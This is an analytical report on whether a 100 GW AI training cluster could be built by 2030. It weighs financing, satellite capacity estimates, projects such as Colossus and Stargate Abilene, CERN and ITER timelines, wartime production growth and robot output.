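Dan Ives, an investor who is usually enthusiastic about technology shares, expects the big companies' cash flow to recover from late 2027 and their spending to grow more slowly after that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dan Ives Sees Cash Flow Rebound In MSFT, META, GOOGL, AMZN*. Both changes would reassure shareholders, but slower spending growth would make 100 GW harder to reach by 2030.

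For now, a lack of equipment limits spending more than a lack of money. In The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026), Sean Hwang of Moody's says the large cloud companies would have invested more in 2026 if they could have bought enough memory. He sees little risk of cuts in 2027, because companies have already committed much of that year's spending. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October, but it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

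### How doubts about money become shortages

Doubts about finance can hold back construction years before any lender refuses a loan, because suppliers also have to decide how much to build. In an invented example, a factory for turbine parts costs $1 billion, takes two years to build and then earns $250 million a year when full. If construction starts in December 2026, the factory doesn't recover its cost until the end of 2032. An owner who believes Fitch's forecast of a peak in 2027 may decide not to build it, even if data-centre companies want more parts than suppliers can make.

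Raising prices is safer for turbine makers than adding capacity, since it brings in money immediately and leaves no empty factory if orders stop. The Information reports that GE Vernova has raised its turbine prices while increasing its dividend and buying back more of its shares. Its customers have nearly stopped buying back their own shares so that they can pay for data centres. Long waits for turbines delay those data centres, which raises their cost, makes a good return less likely and gives lenders another reason to hesitate.

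Buyers can break this cycle by promising to pay whatever happens, as Nvidia did to secure TSMC's wafers. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that hadn't begun. A supplier with a firm contract from Alphabet can borrow against it and build. The same promise from CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, is worth less because investors already worry about its ability to repay its debts.

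## Data centres actually built: satellite counts and project histories

Companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which satellites can photograph. In late 2026 the largest site was about as big as Aschenbrenner had projected. But the largest site's power capacity has been growing about 2.3-fold a year, and matching his table requires 3.2-fold growth. If the 2.3-fold growth continues, a single site would reach 100 GW in late 2031 or early 2032. The world's AI data centres together will probably reach 100 GW around 2030.

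### Estimating capacity from satellite images

Owners often keep a data centre's power capacity secret, but nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a site's capacity in megawatts from pictures of that equipment.

1. Researchers find a site through news reports, permits or freshly cleared land. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish it from a warehouse.
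2. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of products, gives the heat that each unit can remove.
3. They calculate the power available to the computers: IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead. The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.
4. They multiply IT power by the peak PUE to get the power of the whole site.

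At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and a permit for the building lists a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

Permits and company statements provide other checks. An air-quality permit lists the backup generators, whose combined output often matches the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest sites. If the owner has disclosed the number of chips, Epoch AI multiplies it by the server power per chip and adds 14% for other computing equipment. It considers this method more trustworthy than counting fans. At Stargate in Abilene, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

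Similar cooling units can run at different settings, so their true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure. The model's estimates have been 77–118% of other estimates, and Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of the sites in that comparison, so the model may be less accurate at new ones. For Colossus 2, with an estimated 1,246 MW of IT power, a factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW. At the current growth rate, an error of that size moves the forecast date of reaching 100 GW by only about five months.

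Misidentified equipment can cause bigger errors. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no cooling fans visible from above, so Epoch AI's model doesn't work on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the work. SemiAnalysis also uses satellites but sells its results, and it ranks the largest sites differently from Epoch AI. According to *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first with 1 GW of IT power, while SemiAnalysis put it fourth.

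Epoch AI's database also covered only an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026 (plausible range 30% to 78%). Most of its sites are in the United States, and many smaller ones are missing. The database is therefore better for tracking the largest site than for calculating the world's total capacity.

### The world total

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November, puts the capacity of the world's data centres at 120 GW. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that 80% of it is in China, the United States and the European Union. The IEA expects companies to add another 120 GW by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be 90 GW for AI in about four years, or 22 GW a year, which is within Dylan Patel's estimate of 20 to 30 GW for current additions.

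The IEA also tracks 93 large sites built specifically for AI. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that their "inferred potential capacity" grew tenfold in 24 months, to 17 GW in September 2026. The sites should have about 50 GW when complete. Potential capacity is what a site could support, so the sites may have been drawing less than 17 GW.

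Tenfold growth in two years is 3.2-fold a year, which matches Aschenbrenner's rate. But a list of new sites starts near zero, so it exaggerates the growth of the whole fleet. An earlier report, IEA (2026), found that the capacity of such sites had only "more than tripled" in 18 months, which is slightly more than doubling each year. Building may have sped up since, or the IEA may have added sites to its list.

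Adding 90 GW to the 17 GW at these sites gives 107 GW of AI capacity by 2030. The starting point is probably higher than 17 GW, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's power use at tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's. The IEA's forecast therefore supports Epoch AI and EPRI's finding that the world fleet could plausibly exceed 100 GW in 2030. The IEA was also fairly cautious, lowering its outlook to allow for shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment.

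The fleet's average draw would be lower than its capacity. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projects that electricity use by AI data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, while use by conventional ones rises 40%. For total data-centre use to go from 485 to 950 TWh at those rates, AI must have used about 170 TWh in 2025 and would use about 510 TWh in 2030, an average of 58 GW. The November forecast's total of 1,000 TWh raises that average to about 63 GW.

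### Aschenbrenner's table so far

Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating site in early September 2026, at about 946 MW. Aschenbrenner's table has 1 GW for that year, so his forecast was almost exactly right. By late November the site had also passed the number of chips he forecast for 2026, and drew perhaps 1.5 GW including cooling.

His projection came close partly because his starting figure was too low. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Working backwards from 946 MW at that rate gives roughly 170 MW in August 2024, well above the 100 MW in his table. In his projection, power doubles about every seven months. The next table shows what happens if the ten-month trend continues from September 2026.

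| Date | Aschenbrenner's cluster | Largest site on the current trend |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 GW | 0.9 GW |
| August 2028 | 10 GW | 4.7 GW |
| August 2030 | 100 GW | 25 GW |
| April 2032 | – | 100 GW |

If the projection starts instead from the November figure, with cooling included, it reaches about 35 GW in August 2030 and 100 GW in late 2031. Either way, the trend covers barely two years, and extending it for another four assumes that chipmakers, turbine makers and lenders all keep up with it.

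Computing capacity is growing faster than power because newer chips are more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's IT power will grow 1.7-fold by the third quarter of 2028, from 237 MW to 395 MW, while its computing capacity grows 4.5-fold. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months from Colossus 2's 1.475 million H100-equivalents, it would pass 100 million in about June 2030, slightly ahead of Aschenbrenner's date.

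Aschenbrenner's cost estimate also fits this smaller cluster. At Epoch AI's figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, 35 GW would cost just over $1 trillion, though at the $47 billion per gigawatt used in the last section it would cost $1.6 trillion. On current trends, his figures for chips and money look reasonable for 2030, but his 100 GW looks about three times too high.

No site under construction comes close to 100 GW. Meta's campus in Louisiana, one of the largest, should eventually draw about 6 GW, so a 100 GW cluster would equal about 17 such campuses. The 93 sites in the IEA's count will average 540 MW when finished, for a total of about 50 GW, or half the cluster.

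Satellites can't photograph a project before work begins, so this doesn't rule one out by 2030. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range for the time from the start of construction to operation as just over one year to about 3.6 years. A fast developer could start in 2028 and still open by August 2030 if the equipment was already on order. The 10 GW step can be checked sooner, because a site of that size due in August 2028 would have to be well under way by now.

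### Colossus in Memphis and Southaven

Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best evidence against Hossenfelder's view that people are always slow. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, announced the project in June 2024 and had 100,000 H100s running there by early September. The company says it built the data centre in 122 days and added another 100,000 chips in 92 more days.

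xAI saved time by moving into an empty Electrolux factory instead of building a new one. The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers and used Tesla batteries to smooth out swings in demand.

It also started the turbines without an air permit. County health officials considered them temporary and therefore exempt for up to a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center disagreed, and in April 2025 published aerial photographs of 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 421 MW. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines that July, about a year after the first chips began running.

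xAI used the same approach for Colossus 2. It bought a warehouse in Memphis in March 2025 and put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI's satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW. The site came close to a gigawatt in September, eight months after his announcement but still only 18 months after the company bought the warehouse.

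Colossus shows how quickly one rich owner can build a gigawatt when suppliers have spare equipment to sell, but a few of these shortcuts would be hard to repeat a hundred times. The Memphis turbines averaged 12 MW, so a 100 GW cluster would need over 8,000 of them. The number of large empty factories near gas pipelines is also limited, and a regulator that tolerates 35 unpermitted turbines may not tolerate thousands.

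### Stargate in Abilene

Abilene followed a more conventional course. Lancium had announced plans in 2021 for a large computing campus there, intended for bitcoin mining, so some of the work on land and power began years before OpenAI was involved. Crusoe started the first two buildings in June 2024. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that the site would be the first in its Stargate programme, and Crusoe began another six buildings in March.

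Epoch AI judged from a satellite image taken on 26 September 2025 that the first two buildings were probably fully operational. That was 15 months after construction began, which is much longer than Colossus took but far shorter than the median wait for an American power plant to connect to the grid. Workers finished the frame of the last building in November 2025.

Crusoe had planned to power the last six buildings by mid-2026. The later date, the end of 2026, is a delay of about six months, which is modest for a project of two and a half years. The site has a grid connection and its own gas turbines, so it doesn't depend entirely on either. The main local dispute has been over housing and electricians rather than air pollution.

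If Crusoe began 85 more 1.2 GW sites like Abilene today and all kept to Abilene's schedule, they would provide 100 GW by mid-2029. Nothing in Abilene's history suggests that each site would take longer, but the difficulty would be finding 85 times as many chips, transformers and workers at once.

### How much of the plan arrives on time

Forecasts from late 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about the largest sites. Epoch AI (2025) expected several data centres to reach 1 GW of power demand, starting in early 2026, with New Carlisle in the lead. By early September no site had reached 1 GW of IT power, and Colossus 2 had overtaken New Carlisle. Epoch AI also found that construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater paused in January 2025, which will probably make that phase late. These few cases can't give an average delay, but they suggest that once building has begun, delays of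 months are more common than delays of years.

Projects that haven't started are much less certain. The IEA says that planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than those grids can now support at peak, and that some will never be built. Developers' plans for these projects are a poor guide to capacity in 2030, just as the Texas queue was.

Construction of on-site gas plants also lags well behind announcements. Satellite images showed that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects that the IEA tracked in early 2026. The agency expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas power at the world's data centres by 2030. By November, companies had about 180 GW of on-site power planned or under construction in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware. If both figures are right, at most 15% of that US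 capacity will be running by 2030, although some plans may have later dates or use other fuels.

One reason is that on-site gas plants need spare machines. The IEA calculates that their capacity must be 30% to 70% higher than the data centre's demand. That would be 130–170 GW for Aschenbrenner's cluster, so the estimate of 133 GW in the section on power plants is near the low end.

Nuclear power will arrive later still. By the end of 2025, data-centre companies had signed conditional agreements for 45 GW of power from small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. The first of these reactors are not due until around 2030.

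### What China's building rate shows

China has shown that a country can add electricity fast enough. Its National Energy Administration reported that generating capacity grew by 14.6% in 2024, to about 3,350 GW. The increase of roughly 430 GW equals a third of US capacity. Most of it was solar and wind, so electricity use is a fairer measure. Chinese consumption rose by about 630 TWh that year, equivalent to 72 GW running constantly. At that pace, China adds enough supply for a 100 GW cluster about every 17 months, though its factories and households use the electricity.

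This weakens the argument that power systems can't physically grow so fast. But it only partly supports Aschenbrenner, because China's advantage comes from its industry as well as its permissive rules. Its factories already make transformers and solar panels in huge quantities, and its construction crews have been building power plants and lines continuously for decades. An American government could change its permitting laws in a year, but recreating that industry would take longer. The rapid growth also harms the environment. Coal will supply about half the electricity for China's AI data centres in 2030, according to Mint.

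China has plentiful power but not the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. American export controls restrict Chinese companies' purchases of the best chips, and Chinese factories can't yet make adequate substitutes. A country therefore needs both power and chips, and removing every institutional obstacle to power wouldn't end the chip shortage.

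### Could many linked sites count as one cluster?

Several sites could count as one cluster if their chips worked on the same job. A shared name on a map doesn't show that they do, because Epoch AI usually counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre if they have the same owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, which TechSpot put at about 691 MW, already consists of several sites.

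Distant sites can train one model by each holding a complete copy and processing different data. After every step, the sites combine the corrections they have calculated, called gradients, and update all the copies. If a model has 10 trillion adjustable numbers and each correction takes two bytes, a full set of corrections is 20 terabytes. With a common method, each site sends nearly twice that, which takes about three seconds over a connection of 100 terabits a second. If a step takes 30 seconds, the chips sit idle for at most about a tenth of the time, and less if they send some results while still calculating others.

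Distance adds little delay, since light takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 3,000 km through optical fibre. A spread-out machine does have to move data further, as Hossenfelder says, but the amount of data stays the same, and the owner's main problem is paying for enough fibre. Engineers can also let each site take many training steps between exchanges of data, which greatly reduces traffic but may make training less effective. With a hundred sites, a failure at one can hold up the others, and each step has to process so much data that each additional site eventually contributes less to training.

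Linking sites solves the local problems of power, land and permits, but it doesn't create more chips. If the world's AI data centres total 107 GW in 2030, a linked cluster of 100 GW would require nearly all of them, including those of rival companies and governments. A company with a quarter of the total could link about 27 GW, close to what a single site would reach on the current trend.

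## Comparisons with physics projects and wartime production

xAI built its first data centre in Memphis in four months, and the campus in Abilene will have taken about two and a half years. CERN's next particle collider, Hossenfelder's example of how slowly people work, is in its thirteenth year of planning, and nobody has started digging. Most of the reasons for this don't apply to data centres. Wartime factories point the other way, since some of them more than quadrupled their output every year. But governments paid for much of that expansion and told suppliers whose orders to fill first, which no AI company can do.

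### CERN's next collider

A collider smashes beams of particles into each other from opposite directions so that physicists can study what comes out. CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) occupies a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva. Its proposed successor, the Future Circular Collider (FCC), would need a 91-kilometre tunnel about 200 metres below France and Switzerland.

Hossenfelder, in Nautilus, put the cost of CERN's plan for the Future Circular Collider (FCC) at $20 million, which looks like the cost of a single year. Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, budgeted about 20 million Swiss francs (CHF) a year for the FCC, excluding magnets, in *CERN's vision and goals until the next Strategy update* (2020). The finished feasibility study cost CHF 113 million ($128 million), according to Scientific American's *New Plan for Particle Physics Megaproject Leaves out Funding Details*. That is over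 six times Hossenfelder's figure, which helps her argument, but it is still less than 1% of the CHF 15.3 billion (about $19 billion) that the collider itself would cost.

She is right that the planning took years. CERN (2024) dates the first design study to 2014–2018 and the feasibility study to 2021–2025. A decision should follow in 2028, construction should start in 2032, and the first experiments should start in 2045. Physicists and governments have to agree on what they want between these steps. The latest round of that discussion began in March 2024, drew more than 260 written submissions and ended in May 2026, according to CERN (2026).

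It ended when the CERN Council, which represents the member states, voted unanimously to make the FCC the preferred next collider. The Council has not yet approved construction. Its president, Fountas, says in *Regrouping for success* (2026) that the central task is now to find the money. Member states would pay about half, private donors have promised €860 million, and CERN hopes for €3 billion from the European Union. That leaves a gap of roughly CHF 4 billion, according to Swissinfo's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*. Germany, the largest contributor, objects to using the EU's long-term budget, and WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reports that it has also questioned whether the project is affordable.

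People who live above the proposed tunnel have objections too. More than 2,400 people took part in a French public debate that ended on 1 October, and Lyon Capitale's *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN* reports that 80 local politicians had asked for more time and openness. In Geneva, campaigners are collecting signatures for a law that would put CERN's large building projects to an advisory public vote. Swissinfo's *Geneva campaigners demand local say on Future Circular Collider* reports that they expect the collider to send thousands of lorries onto the roads for ten years.

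CERN isn't in a hurry, so these dates are weak evidence of how fast people could build a collider if they rushed. The upgraded LHC will run until 2041, and Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) explains that the LHC's schedule determines the FCC's. CERN says in its slides that more resources could speed up the work. Money is scarcer at CERN than at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which together spend the price of the collider about every ten days.

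Some of the planning would take years even with unlimited money. CERN compared about 100 possible positions for the ring, and crews must drill to find out what rock lies along the route. Gianotti's slides also list compulsory purchase of land and the need to satisfy two countries' laws. In November 2025 the Council said the route, environmental impact and risks all needed more work, according to AlphaGalileo's *CERN Council reviews feasibility study for a next-generation collider*.

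### Three earlier physics projects

The LHC, the Superconducting Super Collider and the fusion experiment ITER are better evidence than the FCC in one respect, because most of the events in their timelines have already happened.

| Project | Planning and agreement | Building | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 1984–1994 | 1994–2008 | New magnets, limited budget |
| Super Collider | 1983–1991 | 1991–1993, then cancelled | Rising cost, loss of political support |
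| ITER | 1985–2006 | 2007–2034 (2024 plan) | Negotiations among governments, faulty first-of-a-kind parts |
| FCC (planned) | 2014–2028 | 2032–2045 | Funding, no need to open before the 2040s |

Physicists made the scientific case for the LHC in 1984, and approval took about ten years. Construction took another 14, even though CERN reused the tunnel of an earlier collider and avoided most of the digging. The LHC's 1,232 main magnets had to be stronger than any that industry had produced in quantity. CERN's *FCC Study media kit* says that developing and installing the magnets took 25 years, a period that overlaps with the wait for approval. In 2001, CERN found that the LHC would cost much more than planned and postponed its opening from 2005 to 2007. Nine days after the first beam circulated in September 2008, a faulty electrical joint damaged a section of the ring, and repairs took more than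 a year.

The Super Collider would have been an 87-kilometre ring in Texas. American physicists recommended it in 1983, President Reagan approved it in 1987, and the government chose the site the next year. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion, partly because engineers decided that the magnets needed a wider opening for the beam. Other countries contributed much less than the US government had hoped. Congress cancelled the project in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and crews had dug over 23 kilometres of tunnel. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls that many American physicists were still sad about the cancellation years later.

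ITER, in southern France, is meant to show that nuclear fusion can release much more heat than it takes to start the reaction. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan discussed the idea in 1985, but the partners didn't sign an agreement until 2006. In between, they redesigned the machine to halve its cost, the United States left and rejoined, and Japan and France argued over which would host it. The seven partners mostly contribute components instead of cash, so parts made on different continents have to fit together. In 2022 ITER disclosed that the edges of some huge steel sections didn't match closely enough to weld, and that cooling pipes had corroded. Research was originally supposed to start in 2016, and repairs and the pandemic helped push the start from 2025 to 2034.

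In one way, these histories support Hossenfelder more strongly than her own example does. Planning took between 8 and 21 years, but construction of the LHC took another 14 years after everyone had agreed to it, and ITER's will take at least 27. Neither machine could have been built within six years, even without committees. The main problem was that engineers were making large components for the first time, and a fault in one of them could stop the whole machine. How far this applies to a cluster depends on how much of the cluster is new.

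### The Manhattan Project

The American programme to build an atomic bomb shows that even unproven technology can be developed quickly. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938 and spent about three and a half years on research and committees. The US Army took charge in the summer of 1942 and tested the first bomb in July 1945, about three years later.

Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making bomb material would work, so the Manhattan Project tried several at once. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one plant separated uranium atoms with magnets, and another pushed uranium gas through barriers with tiny holes. A third plant, added in 1944, used the temperature difference between hot and cold surfaces. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. The uranium plants began as alternatives, but none performed well enough alone, so in 1945 engineers ran the material through all three in turn.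 In 1944 physicists found that the simpler of two bomb designs wouldn't work with plutonium. They switched to the other, which a team was already developing.

Pursuing several methods at once is expensive, because some of the work may be wasted. CERN has a limited budget, and Fountas says its Council did not support developing alternatives in parallel with the FCC. AI companies are closer to the Manhattan Project, since they are ordering large turbines, gas engines, fuel cells and batteries at the same time and using whatever arrives first.

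The project could also use government powers to get materials and land. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, had access to the government's highest priority rating, which obliged suppliers to fill his orders first. When copper was short, the Treasury lent over 13,000 tonnes of silver for the magnet windings. Residents of the sites got a few weeks or months to leave their homes. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, a third to a half of the workforce needed to build 25 GW of data centres a year.

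The first full-size reactor at Hanford began operating about a year after construction started. Situational Awareness says a large nuclear plant now takes a decade. Bureaucracy explains only part of the difference, because the Hanford reactor generated no electricity and returned its cooling water to the Columbia River, and workers are still cleaning up the site. But Hanford shows how much time a government can save if it accepts risks it would normally forbid.

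Aschenbrenner opens his chapter on the trillion-dollar cluster with the physicist Niels Bohr's remark that the Manhattan Project had meant "turning the whole country into a factory". That exaggerates the project's share of the economy, which peaked at about 0.4% of GDP. The project is good evidence about how fast people can approve, design and build something new. It is poor evidence about mass production, because it had to make a few dozen kilograms of bomb material, while a 100 GW cluster needs tens of millions of identical chips.

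Urgent government projects are often remembered because they succeeded. In 1946 the US Army Air Forces began work on a nuclear-powered bomber. The program cost about $1 billion over 15 years and never produced a plane that flew under nuclear power. A fair sample would include failures like this one.

The US government could still put a cluster's orders first, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give chosen contracts priority at companies in the United States. But TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, ASML builds its EUV tools in the Netherlands, and of the three big turbine makers, one is German and one is Japanese. In 1942 Groves could find most of what the Manhattan Project needed in the United States, whereas a president today would have to persuade several other governments to give the cluster priority.

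### How fast wartime factories grew

The best comparison for mass production comes from Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for Epoch AI. They collected cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product, and compared how fast yearly output grew before and after. A figure of 2.8 means factories made 2.8 times as many units as the year before. They use the results to forecast robot production, but the cases are just as relevant to turbines and transformers. The last column is calculated from their figures.

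| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
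| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock multiplies the growth rate by about 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. For fighter planes, for example, growth rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, a factor of about 2.2. Rubber is well above this range and drones are slightly below it. The drone figure is puzzling because, according to the same report, production started in small workshops and rose to over two million a year, which sounds much faster than 1.32-fold growth. The figure may cover a wider range of drones.

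By these standards, the suppliers of a 100 GW cluster are still growing at a peacetime rate. Mitsubishi's plan to double its capacity for large turbines between 2024 and 2030 means growing 1.12-fold a year, and ASML's planned increases are 1.3-fold. If the three big turbine makers could match the growth in artillery shell production from 2027, their output would rise from 60 GW in 2026 to 102 GW in 2027 and 173 GW in 2028. They would then finish their present orders before the end of 2028, about two years sooner than at today's rate. But a shell is a steel case filled with explosive, and adding shifts at a shell factory is far easier than casting more turbine blades. A turbine factory started now is also unlikely to add much output in 2027.

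Wartime growth also depended on converting existing industry. The American government stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942, and the car companies converted their factories to make tanks, aircraft parts and engines. Chipmakers are doing something similar when they move production from phones to AI, though they are responding to high prices rather than government orders. There is no comparable stock of factories that could switch to making large transformers or EUV tools.

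Synthetic rubber is the closest parallel for an industry that has to build its plants from scratch. After Japan cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber, the U.S. government paid for 51 new plants, which private companies ran. Denain and Rivière note that the effort still took four years. A four-year effort that began in December 2026 would end after Aschenbrenner's date, although the first plants would open well before that.

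The historical cases may be too optimistic or too pessimistic for a modern boom. Demand for machines that can replace human labour might be worth far more than any wartime order, which would give manufacturers a stronger reason to clear every obstacle. But a government at war can direct whole industries, and buyers can't. The historical rates also don't show which component would run out first. Output fell sharply as soon as wartime demand ended, and turbine makers and ASML fear a similar drop. Wartime governments dealt with that fear by paying for factories that companies would not have risked building alone.

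In Aschenbrenner's table, the largest cluster grows about 3.2-fold a year for eight years. American wartime production of tanks and synthetic rubber grew faster than that, and production of fighter planes grew a little slower, so the rate has precedents. Sustaining it for eight years would be more unusual, since American mobilisation lasted only about four.

### Which projects overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the management of large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% finished on budget and on time. Results varied greatly by type of project. The cost overruns below are adjusted for inflation and measured against the estimate made when the decision to build was taken.

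| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share that overran by 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | 120% | 55% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| Buildings | 62% | 39% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% |
| Tunnels | 37% | 28% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 16% | 14% |
| Wind farms | 13% | 7% |
| Power transmission | 8% | 4% |
| Solar farms | 1% | 2% |

Flyvbjerg's main explanation is modularity, which means building something large out of many copies of something small. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical factory-made panels. Crews get faster with practice, a broken panel doesn't affect the rest, and the owner can sell electricity before the last row is installed. Crews building a large nuclear plant get little chance to practise, and the plant earns nothing until almost everything works.

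Modularity is probably only part of the explanation. Nuclear plants also face much stricter safety rules than solar farms, because their accidents can be much worse, and the rules can change during construction. Still, wind and solar farms are both modular and both have small overruns, though they differ in many other ways.

The table has no separate row for data centres. If their construction overran as much as that of ordinary buildings, the 35% of their cost that isn't servers and networking would rise by 62%, adding about 22% to the total, or $10 billion per gigawatt. That would be bad for lenders, but it wouldn't determine whether 100 GW is possible by 2030, which depends more on delays. The six-month delay at Abilene is a schedule overrun of about 25%.

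Flyvbjerg's figures also leave out some of the delays that affect a cluster, because they start from the decision to build. Transmission lines do very well in the table, with a cost overrun of 8%, because their costs are predictable after that decision. The figures don't include the years of studies, route hearings and lawsuits that come before it.

### Where a data centre resembles a collider

A large data centre can open in stages, like a solar farm, whereas a collider needs its whole ring before it can run. At Abilene, the first two buildings were probably running while crews were still putting up the other six. Physics Today reports that CERN's reduced version of the Future Circular Collider would save only about 15%, because the tunnel accounts for more than a third of the cost and must still form a complete ring.

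The equipment is also much less experimental. Transformers, gas turbines and cooling towers are commercial products, and although the design of AI chips changes with each generation, manufacturers test large numbers of them before a cluster depends on them. Many new chips do fail, but technicians can usually replace a faulty server while the rest of the site keeps running, whereas the LHC's bad joint shut down the whole machine.

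Agreement is also easier to reach for AI projects. CERN's 25 member states must make the final decision on the FCC, while xAI could buy a warehouse in Memphis and begin. AI companies also face competitive pressure that CERN lacks. China planned its own giant collider, which might have started before the FCC, but it has postponed a decision until 2030 and would now like to join CERN's project. An AI company that waited for its rivals to agree would expect to lose customers to them.

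But private funders can also withdraw quickly. The Super Collider stopped because its funders no longer wanted to pay for it, and lenders could do the same to a half-built cluster. Local opponents can also obstruct a project in Ohio in much the same ways as in Geneva. However, the builder of a data centre can usually move to another county, which would be very hard for CERN because its accelerators and most of its staff are in one place.

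Spreading a cluster over many sites reduces the damage from any one refusal. If each site had an 80% chance of being ready on time, an owner who needed 100 could start 125 and expect about 100 to be ready. A collider is a single project, so its builders can't use spare sites to make up for a delay. This approach relies on delays being independent, but a worldwide shortage of turbines would delay many sites together.

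Parts of the power supply are much more like CERN's ring. A long transmission line is useless until crews have built the last section, and it may need permission from every state it crosses. New nuclear plants share the worst features of the physics projects. They need large specialised parts and strict safety reviews, and they earn nothing until they are finished. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and their cost more than doubled to over $30 billion. A cluster that relied on new long-distance lines or nuclear plants would face the same kinds of delay, so developers have good reason to prefer gas engines and batteries beside the site.

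A project that repeats an existing design can also be the first of its kind because of its size. A 1 GW data centre is now almost routine for the richest companies, but nobody has built one of 10 GW. The buildings of a 100 GW campus could all be copies, but its power system and the project as a whole would have no precedent, so its owner would have little evidence for estimating how long it would take.

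A cluster spread across 100 sites would avoid most of this, but engineers have never linked chips on that scale for one training job. Linking the sites is the part of the project most like the LHC's magnets or ITER's steel vessel, because nobody can be sure how well it will work before trying it. Failure would do much less harm, though, because the owner could still run the 100 sites as separate data centres.

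## Robots: how many could be made by 2030?

Manufacturers will ship roughly 55,000 humanoid robots in 2026. If humanoids could do most manual work by the end of 2027, factories could be making 1.5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. That would be in time for the industrial expansion that Aschenbrenner places in the 2030s, but too late to help much with a cluster due in 2030. Robots would also have to become much more capable, since most humanoids now go to theme parks, shops, laboratories and trials.

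### Output in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière, whose wartime growth rates appear in the last section, estimated global production of five types of robots in 2025. The doubling times are based on the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
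| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, a market that can't grow very large. They consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, because buyers use those for inspection and security. Chinese makers have cut the price of a basic four-legged robot to about $1,600, over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges. The market for robotic arms is mature. Car and electronics factories have bought them for decades, and output now grows slowly.

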